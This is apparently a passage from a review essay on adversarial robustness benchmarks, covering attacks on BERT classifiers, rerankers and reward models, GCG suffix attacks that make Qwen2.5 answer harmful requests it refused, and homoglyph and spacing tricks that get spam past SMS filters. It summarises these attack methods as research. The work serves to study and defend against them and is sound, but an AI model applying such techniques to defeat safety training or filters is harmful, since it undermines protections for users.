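The success rate covers only the items that the model got right before the attack. In the TextFooler test, BERT classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and got 48 of 100 right, about as many as guessing would. The study describes no fine-tuning, so BERT's output layer may never have been trained for the task. If so, the attack only changed arbitrary predictions, and the 93.75% success rate is not evidence of how easily a working sentiment classifier can be fooled.

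An attack success rate of 0% is no more informative when a model starts out this inaccurate, because a useless model can look perfectly robust. For example, no attack can succeed against a program that labels every review positive, and RoBERTa and Flan-T5 may have behaved a little like this. Their accuracies of 20% to 35% at least suggest that they weren't doing the task properly or that the scoring didn't recognise their answers.

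According to the study's methods, RoBERTa also had a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, while BERT classified film reviews. But RoBERTa's inputs averaged fewer than nine words, too short to include a passage, so it's unclear what text the model received. The study's tables give its initial accuracy as 35% in one place and 20% in another. Seven attacks are also very few. If the true attack success rate were 35%, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty.

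The study tested both Flan-T5 and BERT on film reviews and attacked both with TextFooler, so this is the nearest thing to a fair comparison. But the study doesn't specify which of the two tasks Flan-T5's figures come from. The successful TextFooler attacks on BERT changed 22% of the words on average, and the study doesn't report any check that the sentiment stayed the same.

The attack on RoBERTa made about 240 queries per item, and the one on BERT made about 60. The search against RoBERTa ran longer because it never found a successful adversarial example, not because RoBERTa takes more computation to run. Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the number of queries as a drawback of robustness, but the extra queries are work for the attacker.

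The study supports only the claim that two attack programs easily changed the answers of one BERT set-up that was performing at or below chance. To compare the models, a tester would have to fine-tune or prompt all three until they did the same task well, run both attacks on the same few hundred items, and have people check the edits. This would take little compute with models of 110 to 250 million parameters, so it's a good use for small models.

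### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied a task in which failures are easier to define. A text-scoring model gives each text a number. They tested three kinds:

- a *retriever*, which finds passages relevant to a search query and which they built from a version of BERT
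- a *reranker*, which reorders the retriever's results and which they built from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters
- a *reward model*, which rates a chatbot's answers during training and which they built from one with 3 billion.

An attack on a search model succeeds if an irrelevant passage is ranked first. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an answer that people rejected scores higher than the one they chose. Neither definition requires anyone to judge whether the output is harmful. But the search definition works only if the altered passage remains irrelevant, and hundreds of plausible word changes could in principle make it relevant.

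Some attacks added typing errors to the existing text or replaced words in it. Others inserted new text, such as an unrelated sentence. Tamber and colleagues then trained versions of each model on examples of different attacks, and tested each version on the attacks it had been trained on and on the others. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so lower is better for the model.

| Model and extra training | Typing errors and simple word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Inserted sentences |
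|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, none | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Reranker, word swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Reranker, inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward model, none | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| Reward model, word swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Reward model, inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.03% |

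The last column isn't comparable with the other two, because in that column an inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises a good text's score by any amount.

Training on word swaps gave some protection against typing errors, but almost none against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness, but it left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits, while making the reward model slightly less vulnerable to them. A benchmark with only one kind of attack could therefore give the top rank to a defence that does almost nothing against another kind, and a result for one model may not hold for another. The models differ in size, original training and task, so the study can't show which of these causes the difference in their results.

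Hiding the gradients wouldn't protect these models much. In a third kind of edit, another language model proposed plausible replacement words, and the attack needed only the target model's scores. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against every version of every model. Against the reward model without extra training, it took 49 steps on average, compared with 94 for the gradient-guided search.

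The high success rates partly reflect a generous budget of up to 512 rounds of editing. Tamber and colleagues chose this budget because they found that smaller ones made models look more robust than they were. Simple edits still succeeded against the reranker with combined training 80.8% of the time, but they took 273 rounds on average, compared with 122 for the untrained version (counting failed attacks as 512). A tester who allowed only 100 rounds might have concluded that the reranker with combined training was nearly immune. Reports should therefore give the budget alongside the success rate, and preferably results at several budgets.

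The text-scoring models lost little or no ordinary performance, unlike the image classifiers in Bunzel's survey. The reranker's average score on search tests rose from 61.5 to 62.4 with combined training, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. But the text-scoring models gained much less protection than the best image classifiers did.

The worst case matters in ordinary use of a reward model because a chatbot in training learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, so training amounts to a search for the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the standard and the more robust reward models and used another language model as a judge to compare their answers. In one such comparison, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model 46.5% of the time and the one trained with the standard model 42.5%, with the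 rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it was measured in the use the reward model was built for.

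## Whether findings from small models hold for large ones

Tamber and colleagues trained several versions of the same reranker on different attacks, so they could tell that training on inserted text protected it. Researchers often justify using small models on the grounds that they need little compute, which makes it practical to train one many times with one factor changed and trace a difference in robustness to its cause. They expect the same cause to operate in larger models, which have a similar design and learn in a similar way.

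The argument fails if researchers can't isolate causes even in small models, or if those causes don't carry over to large ones. Researchers can isolate causes in small models, though it can take more repetition than most studies include. It is much less certain that the causes carry over to large models.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS, a test of whether natural language inference models understand grammar or rely on shortcuts. It targets three:

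- **Lexical overlap** assumes that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. "The baker thanked the driver" would then imply "The driver thanked the baker".
- **Subsequence** assumes that a premise implies any unbroken string of its words, so "The baker near the driver slept" would imply "The driver slept".
- **Constituent** assumes that a premise implies every complete clause or phrase inside it, so "If the baker slept, the driver left" would imply "The baker slept".

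In HANS, each shortcut gives the right answer on some items and the wrong answer on others. The only possible answers are "implied" and "not implied", so guessing gets 50%.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All runs used the same pre-trained BERT and the same data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

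| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent gives the wrong answer | 3% | 13% | 24% |

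The 100 models performed nearly the same on MNLI, and all of them got the same two-thirds of its items right. But when they were tested on whether swapping the subject and object changes a sentence's meaning, some were almost always wrong, while others were right most of the time.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run finds. Consistent with this explanation, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models that used grammar and those that relied on overlap lie in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

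This much variation makes single runs almost useless for comparing training methods. On the items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points. If a researcher trains $n$ models with a new method and $n$ without it, and both groups vary this much, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = 12\sqrt{2/n}$$

With one run of each model, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 17 points, so a 15-point improvement could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each it is about 5 points, and with 100 it is under 2. Doing this many runs is practical with BERT, but most of the earlier studies that McCoy and colleagues reviewed had fine-tuned a model only once, and none had done so more than ten times.

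Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent from one training run to the next. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the base version and 2.24 for the large one. Much of the base version's variation came from the limited number of test items. With unlimited items, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one.

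### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its data

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains CLIP's effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive training method, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

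To isolate the effect of captions on robustness, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained the same kind of image network on these pictures, either with the captions, as CLIP does, or with the class labels. Both versions showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy on shifted ones, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

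They also trained a Vision Transformer on about 15 million YFCC images without any text, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, using class labels that a program had assigned by searching the captions for class names. This model got 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same images with their full captions got 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

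The other possible causes explained little of CLIP's robustness. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone brought little or no gain. To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on a random subset moves a model along the line. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of CLIP's training images accounts for almost all of its robustness.

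Both versions in the caption experiment learned from the same images, so Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the only reference doesn't apply to it. The objection applies more to the comparison between YFCC and ImageNet models. The models were also weak. The best one trained on Flickr captions got 31.5% on ImageNet, about half the score of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-101. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out this low accuracy and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Captions might help only with far more data. Fang and colleagues partly tested this by starting from the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

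### Why outsiders can't do this with a closed frontier model

An outsider repeating the BERT experiment on a closed model would have to fine-tune it 100 times from the same weights while controlling the random seed and the order of the examples. Some providers don't allow fine-tuning. Repeating the CLIP experiments would require the training data and enough computing power to train the model from scratch on altered versions of the data. Fang and colleagues couldn't do this even for OpenAI's CLIP, because its training data are private, so they trained stand-ins on public images.

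A developer has the access but would still face the cost. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. BERT has about 110 million parameters. If MNLI has about 400,000 training items of 40 tokens each and every run makes three passes over them, 100 runs take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Pre-training the largest Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$. One such run costs more than 6,000 times as much as the whole BERT experiment, and Pythia is small by current standards.

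### What happened to BERT's failures in larger models

If BERT's failures came from something that all such models share, larger and newer models should fail in the same way. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked this for many of the field's standard tests. They went through 177 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 usable *splits*, each pairing a training set with a test set that came from another source or was built to be difficult. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, drawn from five families including RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and trained most of them three times.

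On 14 of the splits, at least one model got over 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three points on data from the new source. A small model was enough in most of these cases. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these splits for further robustness research because they no longer show a problem.

The advice is reasonable, but passing doesn't prove that a model is robust. Only the best of 19 models had to pass, and the new data may have been easier. For example, the largest T5 did slightly better on restaurant and shop reviews (97.5%) than on the film reviews it was trained on (96.0%). Calderon and colleagues' target drop would show whether a result like this came from easier data or a robust model.

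Results varied widely on tests built to be difficult. The table gives the best accuracy among models that scored at least 85% on the matching ordinary test.

| Difficult test | Best accuracy | Change from the same model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | +6.8 points |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | −21.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | −26.1 |
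| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | −42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP (paraphrases with scrambled words) | 50.9% | −42.2 |
| Film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 95.7% | −0.3 |

BERT's most variable weakness on HANS seems to have disappeared in newer models. The 100 BERT models averaged about 62% on lexical overlap, with equal weight given to items where the shortcut works and items where it fails. If the best model's 98.9% covers both kinds of item, that model hardly used the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a version of DeBERTa with only 184 million parameters got 98.5%. So a failure can be specific to BERT and its pre-training, and absent from a newer model that is still small.

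A related weakness remained on another task, PAWS-QQP, though. It also tests whether a model notices that two sentences with the same words can differ in meaning, and the best model answered about half the examples correctly.

The influence of the training data did carry over. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, an inference dataset of higher quality than MNLI, its accuracy didn't fall on any part of HANS. It got only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, so it wasn't simply a better model. Experiments on small models may therefore be more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for predicting its severity.

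### Behavioural tests and contrast sets

Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, which tests separate skills with many simple items, much as programmers test the parts of a program. A model that detects duplicate questions should label "How do I start running?" and "How do I stop running?" as different, and a typo shouldn't change its answer.

All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary duplicate-question test, but one scored only 51% on the CheckList items. No model exceeded 95% on even half of the 53 skill tests, and on seven of them no model exceeded 60%. Larger models usually did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests accuracy dropped by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than the largest T5.

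A *contrast set* is a group of nearly identical items with different correct answers. A model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every item right, which is hard to do with shortcuts. The team gave an 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 an instruction and eight examples for each task. Its consistency was well below its ordinary accuracy, and asking it to reason step by step before answering didn't improve consistency on any dataset.

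Part of this gap is arithmetic. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four items in a set right only 66% of the time. A consistency score is therefore evidence of shortcuts only if it is lower than the model's accuracy on single items would predict. The step-by-step result also comes from a model without the training that modern reasoning models receive, so it doesn't show how those models would perform.

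### Attack results that were too high

Researchers usually count an attack on a text classifier as successful if it makes the classifier change a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues added two conditions: the edited text must still have the same correct answer as the original, and a detector must fail to flag it. They re-examined five attack programs on all 19 models, using 100 items from MNLI and 100 from a news-sorting task.

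The success rates fell sharply. For example, TextFooler's rate on MNLI against the largest GPT-2 fell from 94.9% to 6%. For three of the five programs, the edits changed the correct answer on MNLI about 40% of the time on average.

The first condition is clearly right, although GPT-4 judged whether the answer had changed, and the team estimates that GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time. The detector makes the new rates harder to interpret. It was a BERT model trained on TextFooler's edits, so it was very likely to catch TextFooler's attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. The 6% rate therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

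Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on BERT-era models alone as baselines. For example, a defence that helps BERT with lexical overlap may solve a problem that DeBERTa doesn't have. They argue that fine-tuning a moderately sized model still works better for many single tasks, and that one graphics processor is now enough to fine-tune a better model than BERT. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how frontier models behave.

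### Attack and defence at different sizes

Howe and colleagues studied size more systematically. They fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters from two families, Pythia (whose models share a design and training data) and Qwen2.5. The six tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations and deciding which of two words is longer.

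Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of the text. Ten nonsense tokens don't turn spam into a legitimate email, so this attack mostly avoids changing which answer is correct. The team measured robustness by the share of the model's correct answers that the attack made wrong.

Larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

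Chance accounts for some of this. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary version of the work, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found that the random seed, or the choice between checkpoints from late in the same model's pre-training, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

The effect of the attacker's effort was more regular. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

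$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. With $a = 1$, ten times the computation raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 50%.

The team then tried *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on attacked texts with their correct labels. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. They are therefore easier to protect only if attacked examples are scarcer than computing power.

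Large models were also better protected than small ones when the attacker put the nonsense near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Small Pythia models kept less of their protection on film reviews, so someone who tested only small models would have underestimated this defence. When the attacker put the nonsense at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected.

Training against a weak attack gave a less stable result. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training on random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG. The same team's 2025 study used the same model family but included much larger models, and it found that the smaller ones benefited more.

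Howe and colleagues also estimated, for each model size, how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. Doubling the computation used for training always raised the amount the attacker needed by less than double, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

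That last step is an extrapolation, because attackers had the advantage at every size tested and the predicted change would occur only in larger models. The prediction also assumes that nobody finds a much more efficient attack or defence. Adversarial training is only one of the defences that frontier developers use.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often find that larger models in the same family are more robust, with exceptions. *RARE* (2025) tests systems that look up documents before answering. Qwen3-14B was more robust than the 8- and 4-billion-parameter versions, but the 32-billion version was less robust than the 14-billion one. Qwen3-8B also beat a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that larger models' factual knowledge was slightly more robust, but not significantly, and that size predicted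 robustness poorly across families.

Whether larger models are more robust also depends on the kind of change. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 search models handled altered queries better, but the benefit was clearer for surface changes than for paraphrases. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), rewording the prompt changed small models' scores several times as much as large models' scores. But in *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in mathematics problems, size had no clear effect, and larger Gemma models lost more accuracy. FLUKE's Llama results on mathematics also improved with size only up to a point.

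Whether robustness appears to improve with model size can depend on the metric. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports results for CodeGen, an older family of programming models. Going from 2 to 16 billion parameters raised the share of problems solved under the worst of several changes from 17.4% to 21.7%, but the relative drop from ordinary performance grew from 27.9% to 35.9%.

Very small models can also be too unreliable to show a trend. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text split into unusual tokens. On question answering, the relative drop in performance was 14.7% for Qwen3-4B and 10.8% for Qwen3-14B. On multiple-choice tests, however, Qwen3-4B often failed to follow the instructions, and its robustness scores were close to arbitrary.

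Differences in training can matter more than size. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 15 models that answer moral questions while playing assigned characters. The most robust model scored about 33 times higher than the least robust. Model family explained nearly all the variation, and size explained none. The study attributes this to choices developers made after pre-training.

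Some theory also predicts a benefit from size. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting where a model learns from examples in its prompt, the amount of change the model can safely tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling the tolerance would take four times the capacity. The proof relies on a simplified, linear form of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. Whether the rule holds for real language models is an open question.

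### From fine-tuned classifiers to prompted reasoning models

A trend among Pythia classifiers may not hold for prompted reasoning models. The Pythia classifiers share their pre-training data and fine-tuning examples, while commercial reasoning models differ in their data, their later training and the length of their reasoning. Any of these differences could hide or reverse the effect of size.

The cause of a small model's failure may also be absent in a large one. BERT learned to rely on word overlap while training on MNLI, but a prompted model may never have trained on that task. Gupta and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with a few examples in the prompt. It scored below 70% on ordinary inference items and often did about as badly on items from new sources. It struggled mainly with the task itself, unlike a fine-tuned model that does well until the data change.

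Howe and colleagues also attacked instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 to see whether they would answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Robustness rose steadily with size on this task, although size hadn't helped Qwen2.5 classifiers on spam. The team thinks safety training produced the trend, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

Reasoning adds another variable. A fine-tuned BERT processes a text once and picks a label, whereas a reasoning model can use more or less computation on the same question. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that more computation while answering can improve robustness to attack. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments with images, the reasoning versions were more easily distracted. Experiments on classifiers can't show which effect will dominate.

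Researchers can test an extrapolation within a model family by predicting the largest model's result from the smaller models' results before running it. On spam, this test would have exposed a mistaken extrapolation. In the 2024 results, Pythia models with more than 100 million parameters were markedly more robust than smaller ones, which suggests that robustness increases with size. But in the later study, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 124-million-parameter one.

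Researchers can test, without retraining, whether a cause of errors in small models also affects a closed large model. If experiments on BERT suggest that models rely on a shortcut, researchers can write matched items, some where the shortcut gives the right answer and some where it doesn't, and compare the large model's accuracy on the two groups. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did something similar with their 368 new inference items. Their results suggest that large prompted models share at least one weakness with small classifiers, reliance on MNLI's familiar cues.

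## Matching the benchmark to the system in use

Experiments on BERT can reveal weaknesses that large models share, but they don't tell a firm how often its own system will fail. That is the usual reason for testing general-purpose models instead. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. A robustness benchmark should inform people about the systems they rely on.
2. People now rely mainly on general-purpose models.
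3. Robustness results for small task-specific models don't carry over to general-purpose ones.

If all three hold, the benchmark should test general-purpose models.

The first premise is right for someone who wants to know whether a system is safe to rely on, but it doesn't apply to a researcher testing whether a training method works. The third premise is partly right, since newer models share some of BERT's weaknesses but not others. But if results from small models don't carry over to large ones, results from large models presumably don't carry over to small ones either. A chatbot's score would then be weak evidence of how a small classifier inside a spam filter performs.

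The argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is obviously true of people who chat with an assistant, but robustness benchmarks often cover tasks like sorting messages or grading scans, where users never see which model is running. For these tasks, it's easy to confuse evidence that a model is cheaper or more accurate with evidence that firms use it.

### What online platforms run

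Some direct evidence shows which models platforms use for content moderation. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) reports on a survey by Google researchers that describes platforms using large language models to label training data, detect abuse, help with reviews and appeals, and audit the results. Earlier systems used models like BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on hate-speech datasets. For detection, the survey describes both prompted general-purpose models and smaller models fine-tuned for safety, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

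This supports the second premise only in part. The article's figures come from research studies and don't show how many platforms use each kind of model. A language model can also be part of the process without making the decisions. In one study from the survey, three language models voted on labels for over 48,000 examples of media bias, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. A platform that worked this way would need to test the classifier, because the classifier judges new posts.

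*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes the moderation system deployed on the social network Bluesky. A commercial classifier from the company Hive gives each post separate scores for many categories, and a program called Automod compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. Harmful posts can get through in two ways. Some score just below a threshold, and Automod treats them the same as posts that score 0.10. Others score close to the maximum in a category that has no rule, so Automod does nothing.

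In the second case, the classifier labels the post correctly but the system still fails. A robustness benchmark for the classifier would count the post as a success. A more robust classifier wouldn't help unless someone also added the missing rule.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured the results of Bluesky's moderation, which combines software with human moderators. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post in their dataset, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled as unsafe 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated and 2.7% of randomly chosen posts.

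The low share of unsafe posts matters for anyone who tests on a balanced dataset. Suppose a moderation model catches 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half of the test posts are unsafe, about 95% of its flags are correct. If 2.7% are unsafe, as in the random sample, only a third of its flags are correct. A change in wording that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% would look minor on the balanced test, but on the network it would add about 29 wrongly flagged posts per 1,000.

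The choice of system matters even among those built for moderation. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on hate speech, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and Google's Perspective API. They found that the verdict on the same content depended heavily on the system. Advising a platform to "test general-purpose models" is therefore too vague, since a result for GPT-4o may not hold for Claude.

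A model can also score low because its policy differs from the benchmark's. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests general-purpose models alongside dedicated moderation models. One of the dedicated models, ShieldGemma, misses most of the harms in the BeaverTails dataset, but its policy covers only four types of harm. It could still be useful to a platform that cares about those four, but a platform with a broader policy shouldn't use it by itself, even if it handles misspellings well.

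The system that graded eye scans in the Thai clinics was built for that one job. A hospital's software isn't necessarily a general-purpose model just because such models can now read images. But a single field study from several years ago doesn't show what most hospitals use today, so a tester has to ask the hospital.

### What the cost of text classification shows

Firms that sort large volumes of text have a strong reason to use small models. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received prompts with or without worked examples. The four tasks were to classify the sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB) and of short phrases from reviews (SST-2), the topics of news articles (AG News) and the types of encyclopedia entries (DBPedia).

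The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes, the median response time, and the estimated cost of a million requests at January 2026 prices. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure in the group.

| | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder, F1 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 99.4 |
| Best prompted model, F1 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 91.4 | 98.8 |
| Encoders, median time | 235–622 ms | 98–147 ms | 108–197 ms | 133–206 ms |
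| Prompted models, median time | 345–1,315 ms | 326–1,394 ms | 332–1,435 ms | 406–1,128 ms |
| Encoders, cost | $12–33 | $5–8 | $6–10 | $7–11 |
| Prompted models, cost | $843–2,120 | $192–600 | $276–1,272 | $463–2,702 |

Processing a million IMDB reviews costs about $25 with BERT and about $843 with GPT-4o. The encoders ran on a small rented server that costs $53 per million seconds, and BERT takes 0.48 seconds per review. GPT-4o uses 333 input tokens per review at $2.50 per million and one output token at $10 per million.

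The encoder figure assumes the server is always busy. If a firm paid for it around the clock and used it a tenth of the time, BERT would cost about $254 per million reviews, still less than a third of GPT-4o's price. The estimates leave out the cost of labelling data and of training and maintaining the model. These costs could easily matter more for a firm with only a few thousand messages a month.

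In most of the comparisons, the encoders are faster by a factor of less than ten, not the ten to a hundred given in the paper's abstract. On IMDB, GPT-4o without examples has a lower median time (345 ms) than either BERT (480 ms) or RoBERTa (622 ms).

The accuracy comparison favours the encoders in one respect, because they were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples per task, while the prompted models were given at most a handful per class. The comparison is fair if the firm has that much labelled data. SST-2 may give the encoders another advantage. Valdes Gonzalez's training, validation and test sets for it total 67,349 examples, the size of the dataset's standard training set, which contains many phrases taken from the same sentence. If Valdes Gonzalez split that set at random, the encoders could have trained on pieces of the test sentences.

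Valdes Gonzalez also calls the encoders "robust", but the test items were unaltered and came from the same datasets as the training items, so the results measure ordinary accuracy. They give firms a good reason to use a small classifier for high-volume sorting, though they don't show how many firms have done so. That reason weakens any assumption that language models have taken over this work.

### Spam filters on real phones

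Researchers can also test a deployed system without knowing what is inside it. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent messages to phones running three filtering apps (Mezo, SMS Shield and VeroSMS) with default settings, and checked by hand which ones each app flagged. They registered a new SIM card so that the sender's number had no history and the apps had to classify the messages by their text.

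On unaltered messages, Mezo missed 8% of the spam and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate messages. If only one message in ten were spam, about 29% of Mezo's flags would be wrong. SMS Shield missed 27% of the spam and VeroSMS 24%.

Elsewhere, the study gives lower error rates for some of the same systems, such as 13% missed spam for SMS Shield. These seem to be percentages of all messages rather than of only the spam or only the legitimate messages, because the two figures for each system add up to roughly its overall error rate.

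The team then altered 300 spam messages. Some changes were visible, such as inserting a space or a letter into words common in spam. Others were invisible to the reader, such as replacing letters with *homoglyphs*, characters from another alphabet that look the same. A computer treats the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as different characters. For comparison, the team fine-tuned its own BERT classifier on other messages from the same dataset.

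| Share of spam caught | Unaltered | Spaces inserted | Letters inserted | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| The team's own BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 41.3% |

A benchmark based on this BERT classifier would have greatly underestimated how much inserted spaces affect the apps. BERT lost 5 points, while the apps lost between 25 and 42. On homoglyphs, all four finished at about the same level, and the small differences between them aren't meaningful because the sampling error with 300 messages is about 3 points. The BERT classifier was trained on messages from the test's own source, an advantage the apps presumably didn't have. Even if all the apps run BERT, matching the kind of model wouldn't have been enough to predict their results.

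Salman and colleagues also checked whether the altered messages could reach a phone intact. They sent ten of each type through two messaging systems to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived unchanged, but the sender's messaging app corrupted the control characters that another attack uses to reverse the order of the text. In offline tests that attack lowered BERT's score from 99.0% to 86.5%, so without the delivery check the team would have reported a weakness that spammers can't exploit by text message.

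The test left out some defences that protect real users. Mobile operators run their own filters, which check for suspicious senders and large numbers of similar messages. The test used a new SIM card to avoid the sender checks, so its results describe the apps alone and overstate how much altered spam would get past both the apps and the operators' filters.

The study covered two other groups, and neither is a good guide to what people rely on. The team found no online services dedicated to SMS, so it tested three built for email or general text. One of them, SpamHunter, missed 85% of the spam, and another, Plino, wrongly flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. The other group consisted of spam models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish or download models. A model's presence there doesn't mean that any phone uses it, and only 11 of the 33 models the team downloaded ran. The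 attack results for this group are also hard to trust. A RoBERTa model that caught 68% of the spam in the main test is listed as catching 99.7% of the unaltered messages in the attack test, although that test's 300 messages were a random sample of the same spam.

The team tested the apps from the outside, so the results hold whether the apps contain small classifiers or language models. For the same reason, the results are not evidence for or against the claim that people now rely on general-purpose models.

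### Fine-tuned and compressed models

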